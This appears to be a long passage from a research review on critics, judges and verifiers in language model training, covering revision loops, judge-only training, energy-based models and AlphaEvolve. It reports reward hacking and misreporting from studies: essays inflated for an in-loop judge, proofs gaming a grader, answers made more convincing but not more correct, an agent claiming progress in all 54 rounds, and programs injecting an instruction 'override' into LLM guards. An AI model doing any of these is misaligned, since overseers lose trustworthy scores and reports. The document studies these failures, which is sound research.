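A verdict of accept or reject carries one bit. Picking 1347 out of the whole numbers up to 2020 takes about 11 bits, which a critique can supply by writing four digits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry up to 17 bits, so a 50-token critique can carry about 850. A critic can therefore give the generator a full solution, as the critic trained by Polezhaev and colleagues learned to do. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) similarly distinguishes reranking, which only reweighs the generator's outputs, from critiques, which change them directly. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely, but revision has no such limit. A generator that would almost never find 1347 on its own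 may write it because the critic suggested it, but it may copy a wrong number just as readily.

Wu and Raghunathan measured how much a critic's written feedback helps beyond its verdict. They took perfect verdicts from the answer key and varied only the feedback. An untrained critic's feedback raised final accuracy on hard problems by 5.2 percentage points compared with a bare message that the solution appeared to be incorrect. A trained critic's feedback added another 3.2 points.

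Whether revision helps overall depends on how often it repairs wrong drafts and how often it spoils correct ones. Xie and colleagues describe this with two probabilities. Let p be the share of drafts that are correct, c the chance that a correct draft stays correct, and w the chance that a wrong draft becomes correct. After one round, the share of correct answers is

pc + (1 − p)w.

One simulated critic keeps 70% of right answers right (c = 0.7) and turns 15% of wrong answers into right ones (w = 0.15). Revising with its critiques raises a generator's accuracy from 10% to 20.5%, but lowers another's from 80% to 59%. If these rates stayed constant over many rounds, both generators would end up at about 33%. The same critic can therefore improve answers on hard problems and make them worse on easy ones.

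Five rounds of critiques from GPT-4o raised another model's success rate on a set of difficult programming contest problems from 7.9% to 12.5%. On a set of basic programming problems, the critiques lowered the same model's success rate from 77.8% to 74.6%.

### Self-review, weaker critics and stronger critics

A model that criticises its own drafts often still has the misunderstanding that caused the error. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), people who took a second look at their own answers improved on all three tasks, but no language model improved consistently. On a subjective rating task, every model got worse, by 5.1% to 29.2%. Self-critique also helped little in experiments by Xie and colleagues and by Wu and Raghunathan.

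A fair test of a critic needs a comparison in which the generator revises without a critique, because a second attempt can help by itself. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) includes such a comparison. Seven recent models each wrote complete data science projects, including code and a short paper, and each graded projects by all seven. The models then revised their own projects twice, using the grader's scores and comments. In the comparison, they had the same time and tool calls but received no feedback.

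The six models other than the writer scored the final projects at 73% on average when the writer had received feedback and 65% when it hadn't. Much of that difference came from one weak writer, Claude Haiku 4.5. Without it, the averages were 78% and 74%. Claude Opus 5.5, the best writer, scored 94% with feedback and 93% without, while GPT-6 Luna scored 87% and 78%. Alexander concludes that weaker models generally don't improve stronger ones. But the strongest writers had little room to improve, so the test is weaker evidence of how much a weak critic could help them on a harder task.

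Of 147 runs with feedback, 16 ended with a lower score than their first draft. Revision with feedback fixed more projects that had failed to run than unaided revision did, but it also broke more that had worked. The scores are imperfect evidence of quality. About half of the score changes between rounds were no larger than the differences between repeated gradings of the same project. When Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a good project, only one of them, the use of simulated data, substantially changed its score.

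A stronger critic is usually better, but even a strong one may not help. Xie and colleagues tried untrained critics of three sizes that could see the results of running the code. A critic with 32 billion parameters improved a generator of its own size by 50% in relative terms, but made a 7-billion-parameter generator 11% worse. Judging from these percentages, each generator probably solved only about ten problems at first, so the 11% drop could be a single problem.

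### Critics rewarded for successful revisions

Xie and colleagues got better results with a critic trained by their method, CTRL, which rewards critiques that lead to successful revisions. The trained critic doesn't see test results when in use. The table shows results on the contest problems, where 7.9% of first drafts were correct. The middle two columns are shares of all problems.

| Feedback | Correct after revision | Wrong drafts repaired | Correct drafts spoiled | Spoiled, as a share of correct drafts |
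|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's own critique | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 23% |
| Raw test results | 9.0% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 17% |
| GPT-4o's critique | 10.7% | 4.8% | 2.1% | 26% |
| CTRL critique | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% | 11% |
| CTRL critiques, five rounds | 16.2% | 9.2% | 0.9% | 11% |

The CTRL critic repaired about as many drafts as GPT-4o did, and did better mainly because it spoiled fewer correct ones. The comparison lacks a test of the generator revising without feedback. Self-critique is the nearest substitute, and it added only half a percentage point. The CTRL critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger generator than the one it trained with, raising its success rate from 20.6% to 23.0% in one round. On the basic problems, five rounds with this critic added less than one point.

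Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to mathematics in *RefCritic*. They first trained critics to imitate critiques with correct verdicts. On AIME25, a set of problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, this raised the accuracy of one critic's verdicts from 52% to 81%. Yet revision with this critic raised the generator's success rate only from 14.4% for first drafts to 15.0%. A critic that rejected every answer would also have been more than 81% accurate on an ordinary sample of this generator's answers, because about 86% of them were wrong.

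They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

(1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) + λ × (share of revisions that are correct).

The second part counts only when the critic rejects a wrong answer, and λ sets its weight. With the two finished 14-billion-parameter critics, one generator's success rate rose from 14.4% to 21.2% and another's from 49.1% to 56.3%. The paper's reported gains of 6.8 and 7.2 are therefore percentage points. With self-critique, the same generators reached 14.5% and 50.0%. The scaffold sends an answer back for revision only if the critic rejects it, so a correct answer is at risk only if the critic wrongly rejects it.

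Most of the first generator's gain didn't depend on rewarding successful revisions. An equally long training run without that reward (λ = 0 throughout) reached 19.6%, so the reward added 1.6 points. Better verdicts help because the generator can use them to decide when to try again. If every problem were equally hard, a critic that rejected every wrong answer and prompted a fresh attempt, without giving any advice, would raise the success rate from 14.4% to 26.7%. The increase would be smaller on real problems, which vary in difficulty, but the calculation shows why a gain from revision is weak evidence that the written advice was good.

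Many tasks have no tests or answer key. For these, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, rewarded critics by how often an AI judge preferred the revision to the first draft. They covered dialogue, summaries, question answering, mathematics and code. On GPT-4's 10-point ratings, first drafts averaged 5.25, revisions that models made without a separate critic averaged 5.97, and revisions guided by the best of the trained critics averaged 6.62. Revising without a separate critic therefore accounts for about half of the gain. Because the critics were both trained and evaluated using AI judges, some of the rest may come from changes that such judges overrate.

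### Training a generator inside the loop

Self-Trained Verification starts from the observation that a model can often find an error by comparing an answer with a correct solution, even if it can't find the error alone. Wu and Raghunathan gave one copy of a model the correct solution and trained another copy to give the same verdicts and feedback without seeing it. They also rewarded the second copy for correct verdicts. On hard mathematics problems, the loop reached 27.4% with this critic and 20.6% with an untrained one. On hard science questions, the figures were 42.4% and 11.4%. A version of DeepSeek's meta-verifier, in which GPT-5.2 graded the critic's feedback, had little effect.

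They then took a generator that ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped improving and trained it inside the loop. It wrote a draft, revised it using the trained critic's feedback, and earned a reward if its final answer was correct. This training raised the accuracy of its first drafts, written without the critic, from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard problems. On problems that the original model had failed in all 32 attempts, first-draft accuracy rose from 10.7% to 14.7%. The same amount of further ordinary training brought no gain. Training with the critic therefore improved the generator even when it worked alone, although the critic never supplied the reward.

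Practice at revising seems to have produced most of the gain in first-draft accuracy. When the generator criticised its own work during training, its first drafts improved from 23.7% to 29.8% on the two groups of problems combined, compared with 31.2% with the trained critic. The trained critic made more difference when the loop ran for 20 rounds, with accuracy reaching 43.3%, compared with 39.4% with self-review. All these versions used known answers for the reward, so the results don't show what happens when the reward depends only on the critic's approval.

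### A weak critic for a stronger model

A weak critic may still be useful if pointing out a possible problem is easier than solving it. Jin, Li and colleagues tested this with pairs of models in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026). In one pair, the critic solved 40% of a set of competition problems and the generator solved 71.7%. Revising with the critic's feedback raised the generator's score to 75.0%, or two more problems out of 60. With another pair, the gain was 1.5 points on graduate-level science questions and 10.5 points on a test of following instructions. The researchers compared revised answers with answers written in a single pass, so some of the improvement could come from the second pass rather than the critique.

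Misleading critiques removed the benefit. The generator answered 83.8% of the science questions correctly at least once in 16 attempts without critiques, and 90.4% with them. When the researchers reused critiques that had turned correct answers into wrong ones, the figure fell to 83.3%.

For training, the researchers therefore kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct and a separate check found the critique relevant and useful. The stronger model, with the critique in its prompt, then served as the teacher for a copy of itself without the critique. Average accuracy on following instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

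This filter requires known correct answers. The experiment shows that a strong model can learn from a weak critic when someone can pick out the critiques that led to correct revisions. It provides little evidence about supervising work that nobody can check, because filtering would then require the kind of judgment that the weak critic is supposed to make unnecessary. The test without training is more relevant to that case because the generator received unfiltered critiques, but the gains on difficult reasoning were small.

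### Ratings that rose while essays did not improve

Revision can exploit a critic's errors even if no weights change. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, showed this with personal essays for college applications. One model played both author and judge. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, the author rewrote it, and the process repeated five times. The initial 23 essays were written by people, and three human raters scored each version with the judge's rubric.

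With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores climbed well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. The human raters and the judge agreed about improvements in grammar and punctuation, but not about depth, detail or style. A separate copy of GPT-3.5, which saw one essay at a time and none of the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ratings, so the inflated scores came from the judge taking part in the loop. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings also stopped being statistically significant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts.

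GPT-4 showed a weaker effect, with human ratings rising in the later rounds. Both models are long obsolete, and no later study seems to have repeated the essay experiment with human raters. *LLM Review* (2026) found that human ratings and an AI judge's scores agreed closely on creative writing revised after peer feedback. This is some evidence that the problem isn't general, but it doesn't show whether the agreement changed from round to round.

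The closest later parallel is a loop for writing mathematical proofs, which Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*. A model wrote and revised each proof until its own grader gave full marks five times in a row. The loop reached this point on 28 of 30 difficult problems, but most of the resulting proofs were completely wrong according to a grader that had a reference solution. Dang and colleagues traced this to a loophole in the internal grader's instructions. They use the term "cognitive well" for a loop that settles on a wrong proof which both the generator and the grader consider essentially correct.

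Their remedy resembles the fresh judge in the essay experiment. A model extracts the unproved claims on which a proof depends, and new copies of the model that haven't seen the proof try to prove or disprove each claim. With the same model and a comparable amount of computation, this raised the score on the 30 problems from 34% to 55%. They also found that a strict grader, which wrongly passed 17% of bad proofs, worked better in the loop than one that agreed more often with human marks but wrongly passed 27%. As with selection, wrong acceptances do more harm than wrong rejections.

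### Whether readable critiques expose the hacking

Hacking should be easier to notice in written critiques and revised drafts than in a rising score. In one known case, a proof that passed the internal grader five times included the sentence "I have not found a complete solution." In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an optimiser learned to start every explanation with a standard preamble full of keywords that the judge favoured. Wu and Raghunathan give examples of an untrained critic that rejected an answer and then produced feedback defending it as correct. Anyone who read these texts would have suspected a problem, but nobody reads them in an automatic loop unless its designers add that step.

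Other errors are harder to spot because the critic's verdict is correct. Tang and colleagues found that critics often reach correct verdicts through flawed or superficial reasoning. Even while correctly rejecting a solution about divisibility, Wu and Raghunathan's trained critic advised the generator to consider an impossible case, in which two numbers are even but not both divisible by 2.

Training can also make wrong answers more persuasive. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a generator to get approval from a copy of itself. In one run, the approval rate rose from 65% to 81% while accuracy stayed at about 24%. A different model also accepted the generator's wrong answers more often. The approval rate rose like this in three of five runs. The experiment did not test revision, but a generator trained for its critic's approval inside a revision loop would be under the same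 pressure.

The experiment with planted flaws by Saunders and colleagues is the most direct evidence that critiques help people. The critics in that experiment were not part of a loop that rewarded approval, so the result may not apply to drafts already revised to satisfy a critic.

A complete record of an agent's work can also lack the fact a judge needs. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent repeatedly change a product whose success depended on simulated users. The agent reported an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of the changes had no effect or made things worse. A judge read the full text, every change and its own earlier verdicts, yet 44% of the changes it accepted had made results worse. In a second task, where the product itself showed whether it met the specification, the judge no longer accepted failures as progress. The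 experiment is a small pilot, but it suggests that a more capable judge would not have solved the problem in the first task, because the users' response was not in anything the judge could read.

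## Experiments on models trained only to judge and then asked to produce

The last way to convert a verifier is to have its own network produce answers. Several groups have tested this by training models only to judge and then giving them ordinary questions with no candidate answer. Most of these models got better at answering, and some did better than models trained on answers.

All the models in these experiments were language models that could already answer questions before they were trained to judge. The experiments can therefore show that learning to judge improves a model's ability to answer, but not that it creates that ability.

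### Critiques that contain solutions

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, took 50,000 questions with answers from educational websites, about two thirds of them on mathematics. GPT-4o, now an old model, wrote a critique of each answer, ending in a verdict of right or wrong. It judged about 56% of the answers correct. The researchers then trained smaller models to write these critiques, by minimising

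−log P(critique | question, answer).

During training, the models received answers only as input, so they were never trained to write them. In the tests, they received only a question and had to solve it. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | Best result from training on answers | After training on critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3% | 24.0% | 27.5% |
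| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4% | 38.2% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8% | 50.4% | 57.1% |

The advantage over training on answers is 3.5 to 10.4 percentage points, which the paper reports as 4% to 10%. The last model needed only eight GPU-hours of training to come within a point of one that had used 1,152 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, on the five benchmarks where the researchers compared them.

The models may have learned GPT-4o's solutions from its critiques. One of the 50,000 answers contained the false claim that mitosis produces eggs and sperm, and GPT-4o's critique corrected this to meiosis. A model that learns to write this critique also learns the fact. Similarly, a critique of the wrong answer to the problem about Tim's cable bill would contain most of the right calculation.

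The experiment has a good control for the teacher's knowledge. One comparison model trained on answers that GPT-4o had written to the same questions, so it had access to the same teacher's knowledge. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math, it reached 50.4%, while training on critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini led to 52.0%. Length doesn't explain the difference either, since critiques about as long as ordinary answers still led to 55.2%. The teacher's knowledge may well have contributed, but it also mattered whether the model received that knowledge as answers or as critiques.

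Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, trained models on their own critiques, without a teacher. Each model wrote answers and critiqued them, and the researchers used an answer key to keep only the critiques that reached the right conclusion. For comparison, they trained the same model on an equal number of its own correct answers. A 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four benchmarks was 58.5% before training, 59.1% after training on answers and 61.7% after training on critiques. A 14-billion-parameter model also gained slightly more from critiques than from answers, but two models with 1.5 billion parameters gained almost nothing.

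This shows that a stronger teacher isn't necessary. But the experiment doesn't separate judging from solving, because each critique of a wrong answer also had to give the right one. Training on a thousand such critiques raised the 7-billion-parameter model to 60.8%, and adding 500 critiques that confirmed correct answers raised it to 61.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from critiques that included a corrected answer. The researchers did not train a model on the confirmations alone.

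But when the same researchers trained this model on GPT-4o's original critiques, its accuracy on a set of competition problems fell from 55.6% to 44.8%. They attribute the drop to the critiques' short reasoning, since the model normally reasons at length.

Wang, Yue and Chen checked 50 of GPT-4o's critiques and found about 20% faulty. In one example, GPT-4o approved the roots (−5 ± i√4191)/86 for the equation 43x²/5 + 5x + 28/5 = 0, where the −5 should be −25. Wang, Yue and Chen noticed that the answer was wrong, but their own correction is wrong too, so even people who know there is an error can struggle to check a short calculation.

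The models also remained poor critics of their own work. When asked how many ways there are to pair one of four bowls with one of four glasses, a model approved its wrong answer of 1 in one attempt and rejected its correct answer of 16 in another. Letting the model critique its answers and try again lowered its accuracy on a standard mathematics benchmark from 78.8% to 77.9%. These results fit the view that the model learned mostly mathematics from the critiques, and less about judging.

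### Preferences without explanations

A model can't copy a solution from its training target if the target is only a preference. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues used about 40,000 examples to train a model that reads images as well as text. Each example had an image, a question, two answers and a label saying which answer a person or a GPT model preferred. The researchers threw away the written explanations that came with the labels. The model reasoned in its own words and then named the better answer or declared a tie. Its reward was

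0.9 × (1 if the choice matches the label) + 0.1 × (1 if the response has the required format).

The judge-trained model's overall average on visual benchmarks rose from 54.3 to 57.4, a relative gain of 5.7%, which is the figure in the paper's summary. That average includes two tests of judging, but the average on the other 22 benchmarks also rose, from 53.4 to 56.4, although the score on one of them fell slightly. A model trained from the same starting point on visual problems with known answers averaged 56.7 on those 22. Its judging score fell from 61.3 to 57.2, while the judge-trained model's rose to 68.1.

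The required format may explain some of this, because it makes the model reason before it answers, which often helps by itself. The researchers tested this possibility by asking the untrained model to reason first and by training another copy with a reward for the format alone.

| Average score | Untrained | Told to reason first | Trained on format only | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and general questions | 58.6 | 57.4 | 57.4 | 60.7 |
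| Image reasoning | 42.1 | 43.2 | 43.9 | 45.8 |
| Charts | 73.3 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 74.5 |
| Video reasoning | 46.3 | 49.3 | 49.5 | 53.2 |
| Judging | 61.3 | 62.0 | 62.6 | 68.1 |

On image and video reasoning, the format accounts for nearly half of the gain. The format made perception slightly worse, whereas judge training improved it. The researchers suggest that choosing between two descriptions of an image forces the model to look for details that one of them got wrong. This seems plausible, but they didn't test it separately from the other effects of the preference labels.

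In another experiment, copies of the model were trained to imitate the discarded GPT explanations. Their overall average stayed between 53.6 and 54.4, about where it started. Training on written critiques, even those from a stronger model, therefore doesn't always improve what a model produces.

Most of these experiments used Qwen models, which may respond unusually well to further training. The models tested from other families also improved, but by less. The same preference training raised the average scores of two MiMo-VL versions by 1.3 and 1.7 points and Llama-3.2-Vision's by 1.2, compared with 3.1 for Qwen. In the critique experiment, DeepSeek-Math improved less than either Qwen model. The size of the effect in Qwen models is therefore probably a poor guide to its size in other models.

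Most surprisingly, the model's success rate rose from 2.7% to 3.5% on a benchmark of computer tasks and from 14.0% to 16.3% on one of web tasks, although its training involved no clicking or typing. Both benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks, so the improvement amounts to a handful of tasks and may be due to chance. A second judge-trained model, which had first trained on visual problems, completed none of the computer tasks before or after learning to judge. The four models trained only on visual problems also completed none of them. These results are therefore weak evidence that judge training improves acting, but better evidence that it can leave an existing ability to act in place.

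The judge-trained model could also both generate and select answers in a best-of-n system. It answered each question 128 times, compared its answers in pairs, and kept the winner of each pair until one was left. This raised its average score on five benchmarks from 54.9 with a single answer to 64.0. A majority vote scored 58.3, and selection scored 59.4 when the untrained model made the comparisons. At least one of the 128 answers was correct for 93.9% of the questions, though many lucky guesses probably raised that figure.

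### Judging by solving

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, made a more direct comparison between training to judge and training to answer. They used three Qwen2.5 models and one set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. In each of 1,000 training steps, the judging version of a model answered some problems, a program marked the answers with an answer key, and the model then had to say whether selected answers were correct. Half of the selected answers were correct, so giving the same verdict every time would have earned only half the reward. The answering version was rewarded for correct answers and never practised judging.

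The table gives each model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, then its accuracy at judging solutions from a different model.

| Parameters | Answering, trained to answer | Answering, trained to judge | Judging, untrained | Judging, trained to answer | Judging, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
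| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

On average, training models to judge improved their answering about as much as training them to answer. Chen and colleagues add that training to answer does little for judging. Their results support this for the two smaller models, but for the 7-billion-parameter model, training to answer improved judging by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points from training to judge.

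Despite the similar averages, scores differed on some benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter judge did better than the model trained to answer on three benchmarks, but scored only 11.7% on the 2025 problems of one competition, where the other model scored 18.1%.

A more serious gap in the comparison is that the paper doesn't report how well the untrained models answered these six benchmarks. Matching another method isn't impressive if that method achieved little. For the smallest model, the paper gives a partial baseline from a test on four benchmarks in which a majority vote chose the final answer. The untrained model averaged 23.1%, compared with only 23.4% after training to answer and 25.1% after training to judge. For the two larger models, the paper doesn't show how much either kind of training improved answering.

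The 7-billion-parameter judge used an average of 1,152 tokens per problem, about a quarter of the 4,458 used by the model trained to answer. Chen and colleagues think the judge learned to notice its mistakes sooner and so avoided pointless rechecking. But there is again no figure for the untrained model, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from judge training shortening the reasoning and how much from answer training lengthening it.

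Training a model to judge may improve its answers because it judges by solving the problem again and comparing, which can also distort measurements of the generation-verification gap. If it has to judge the answers 34 (correct) and 42 (wrong) to the question about Tim's bill, it earns both rewards when its own answer is 34, neither when it is 42, and one when it is 26, because it then rejects both. If the model judges this way, training it to judge amounts to training it to answer with a noisier signal.

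None of these experiments rules out practice at solving as the explanation. A good test would be to make the model give its verdict immediately, without reasoning, and then see whether its answers to new problems still improved. If they did, something else would have to explain the improvement.

Chen and colleagues have some evidence that their judges learned to notice errors. They took partial solutions to 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes, and asked models to continue the solutions. The judge-trained model reached the right answer more often than the untrained model or the one trained to answer. But a model that had learned to ignore the partial solution and start again would also do well on this test.

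The explanation may not matter much for training. Alternating between training to answer and training to judge produced averages of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three model sizes, each higher than training only to answer.

### Networks that output only a score

A cleaner test would begin with a network that had never written anything. Energy-based models come close. An energy-based model takes a question x and a candidate answer y and returns a single number E(x, y), called the energy. The energy should be low if the answer fits the question and high if it doesn't. One can read it as a probability,

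P(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Z,

which is the formula for the score-tilted distribution, with the energy as a negative score and no original generator to favour some answers in advance.

The network can't write, but a program can use it to find an answer. The program starts with a random guess and repeatedly moves it in the direction that lowers the energy fastest:

new guess = old guess − α · ∇E(x, old guess).

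Here ∇E describes how the energy changes as the guess changes, and α sets the step size. The weights stay fixed. Suppose the energy for Tim's bill is (y − 34)² and α is 0.25. A guess of 42 moves to 38, then 36, then 35, halving its distance from the correct answer each time. With text, the guess can be a list of probabilities for the next token, which a program can also adjust gradually.

This works badly if the energy is low in the wrong places. If the energy has a second dip at 42, a guess that starts nearby will settle there. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes how such dips arise. With little training data, the low points of the energy are the training examples. With more data than the network can memorise, low points appear that match nothing in the data, like a verifier's blind spots. With much more data, the low points join into a smooth region,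 and the network can produce new examples that resemble the real ones.

The traditional training method is contrastive. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that it lowers the energy of real examples and raises it elsewhere, because a network that gave everything a low energy would be useless. This trains the network only to judge. But the number of possible wrong answers grows exponentially with the size of an answer, and training can raise the energy of only a few of them.

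Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, avoid this problem by training the network through the search. They run the descent from a random guess, measure how far the result is from the correct answer, and adjust the weights so that the next descent ends closer. Their network outputs only a score, but its training depends entirely on the answers that the score leads to, so it is a less clean test of a model trained only to judge than it first appears.

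The descent may work because of that training. Christian and colleagues used gradients to find high-scoring text for ordinary reward models, which had learned only from preferences, and got strings that no sensible person would write. The two searches differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that a score-only network needs preparation before it can produce good answers.

Gladstone and colleagues trained small language models from scratch and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the real next token. An energy-based model did slightly worse than an ordinary one on text like its training data (33.4 against 31.4) but better on three of four other datasets, including school math problems (43.3 against 49.6). Using more computation on each token, through extra descent steps and by picking the lowest-energy result of several, improved the energy-based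 models by up to 29%. The models were too small to score well on accuracy, so these results don't show that they can solve the math problems.

They also argue that using one network as both verifier and generator avoids the usual problem of the generator finding the verifier's errors. Their evidence is that picking the best of five guesses helped, and helped more with longer training. Five guesses give very little chance of finding a verifier's errors, so the problem could easily return in a larger search.

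Later systems have moved further from pure scoring. In *OpenEBFM*, Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 268 million to 1.03 billion parameters, which beat comparable GPT-style models on most of 26 tasks. Their network uses an energy to adjust an internal representation, but a separate output layer then produces the tokens. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) keeps more of the original idea, using 21 descent steps on puzzles such as difficult mazes, but it also trains the network through the descent.

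### Whether judge training keeps a model safe

In the experiments, language models trained only to judge kept their ability to produce, and often improved it, although no reward depended on producing. This is strong evidence against relying on judge-only training to make a system safer by keeping it weak at everything else. Anyone who assesses such a judge should therefore test what it can do when asked for answers or actions, and repeat the test after further judge training. Replacing the output layer with one that returns only a score prevents people from simply asking the model for an answer. But someone with access to the weights can still search for answers that the model scores highly, and the results depend on how the network was trained.

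These models became more capable, but the experiments contain no sign that they began to pursue goals. This stage of training rewarded them for matching known labels, regardless of what anyone did with the verdicts, so it kept one of the properties that make a judge look safer than an actor. A scaffold that passes on only the verdict also keeps the judge's output small, but that protection disappears when someone calls the model without the scaffold.

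None of the four studies of judge training measured refusals, deliberate deception or reward hacking afterwards. The experiment with images included the closest measures, two tests of whether a model describes things that aren't there. Scores rose from 67.9 to 71.3 on one and from 3.80 to 3.86 on the other. Because these tests measure accurate perception, a model could do well on them and still mislead people in situations that reward deception.

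Training a model to judge could weaken the tendency to refuse harmful requests that it learned in earlier training. If the training data include pairs of harmful answers, a judge that declines to compare them earns no reward. These results don't show whether this weakening happens. Developers could easily check by giving the model the same harmful requests before and after it learns to judge.

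## Case reports from mathematics, chemistry and protein design

Researchers who use a verifier to direct a large search usually want a theorem, a drug or a protein, and they learn about the verifier's errors along the way. Their case reports show that a particular failure or success can happen, but seldom how often, because people write up the striking runs and rarely count the others. The reports are also weak evidence about causes, because a run that worked usually differs in several ways from one that failed. Their advantage is scale, since some of these searches try millions of candidates, and a proof or a laboratory test can later show which of the selected candidates were good.

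### Scoring functions written by hand

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to improve computer programs. The user supplies a first program and a scoring function, which is ordinary code that runs a program and returns a number (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025, *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*). The language model rewrites some of the better-scoring programs, the scoring function grades the new versions, and the best of them become the starting point for the next round. Best-of-n doesn't build on earlier results in this way, so AlphaEvolve can move much further from anything the language model would have written at first.

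For most of the problems, the evolving programs searched for an answer instead of outputting one directly. Each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, so a single call to the language model could lead to millions of trials that each took little computation. AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of 67 mathematical problems and matched it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central sphere, one more than the previous record.

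Georgiev and colleagues also observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited loopholes in the scoring function. Terence Tao, a co-author, wrote in *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating" them. A typical loophole arises when a condition has to hold everywhere but the code checks it only at certain points. Suppose a curve must never go below zero, but the code checks only whole numbers. The code would accept (x − 2)(x − 3), which is never negative at a whole number but equals −0.25 at x = 2.5.

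The clearest case came from the first problem they tried. The task was to find a function f that makes this ratio as large as possible:

(smallest value of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx for t from 0 to 1) / (∫ |f(x)| dx)².

The scoring function estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. Sooner or later, it always proposed a highly irregular one that exploited the numerical method and got an impossibly high score. As a simpler example, suppose the code estimates the area under a curve by averaging its height at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. A curve that is zero except for spikes at exactly those points, each 100 high and 0.001 wide, has an area of about 1, but the code would report 100. Mathematicians had already proved that the true ratio can't exceed 0.411, so a false score was easy to recognise, but most verifiers have no such limit.

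To fix this, they propose allowing only functions made of flat steps of a fixed width, whose integrals the code can calculate exactly. They didn't go back to test this on the original problem, but the same restriction worked on related ones. On one, AlphaEvolve used a function of 50,000 steps to raise a lower bound to 0.961, from 0.889, the best known value when they began. The runs on related problems also used the time-limited search, which the runs on the original problem had not, so the comparison can't show that the restriction alone prevents cheating.

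A problem about moving furniture required a more careful verifier from the start. The task was to find the largest solid that can pass through a corridor with two turns in different planes. Code that tested only widely spaced positions could miss a collision between them, so the researchers divided the journey into very small movements and counted only the parts of the solid that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This guaranteed a volume of at least 1.81, less than 2% below their estimate of the solid's actual volume, 1.84. The best earlier design had a volume of about 1.77.

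Exact checking is often too slow to apply to every candidate. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a search for a bound on how fast computers can multiply large matrices. The search uses fast, approximate arithmetic. A separate program then recalculates only the best result with exact fractions, rounding where necessary in the direction that keeps the bound valid. A final check like this rejects false results, but the search may already have used much of its computing time on them.

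Exact arithmetic doesn't close a loophole in the information a program receives. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, studied a procedure that repeatedly modifies a geometric shape to remove its badly behaved points. Bérczi wanted to find a rank, calculated from the shape, that keeps falling as the procedure runs, since this would prove that the procedure ends. In early runs, some programs exploited signals that change with time, such as the number of components the procedure had added. A rank based on that number could fall at every step without measuring any progress. Bérczi then gave the programs only fixed measurements of the current state and tested that identical inputs produced identical outputs.

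The test set was also a weakness. AlphaEvolve found a rank that met the requirements on all 71 test shapes, which suggested a general conjecture. Bérczi then found a counterexample. After he extended the set to 100 shapes, AlphaEvolve found another rank that worked on all of them. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the rank works in general.

Scoring becomes even easier to exploit when it depends on a language model. Georgiev and colleagues tried a logic puzzle in which three guards, some of whom may lie, stand before doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. A program may ask two yes-or-no questions before it opens a door. Cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found a logically perfect strategy, but it earned only $83 on average because the models misunderstood its convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised this to $94. Later programs told the guards that a system error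 required them to tell the truth. The final program changed the puzzle's rules by announcing an override of the guards' instructions, and it earned the full $110.

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, describe programs that got a high score by returning an unexpected type of data. Their interface for AlphaEvolve, which 11 mathematicians used for more than 2,300 experiments, includes an agent that looks for known loopholes before a compute-intensive run starts. This should prevent much wasted computation, but is less likely to help with new loopholes.

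### Formal proof checkers

A proof checker comes close to being a verifier with no false positives. Mathematicians write a theorem and its proof as code in a language such as Lean, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. If the kernel has no errors, it accepts only valid proofs. False positives then no longer limit what selection can achieve, so developers can search as much as their budget allows, and failed attempts use up only computing time. Learned proof verifiers such as DeepSeek's don't offer this guarantee.

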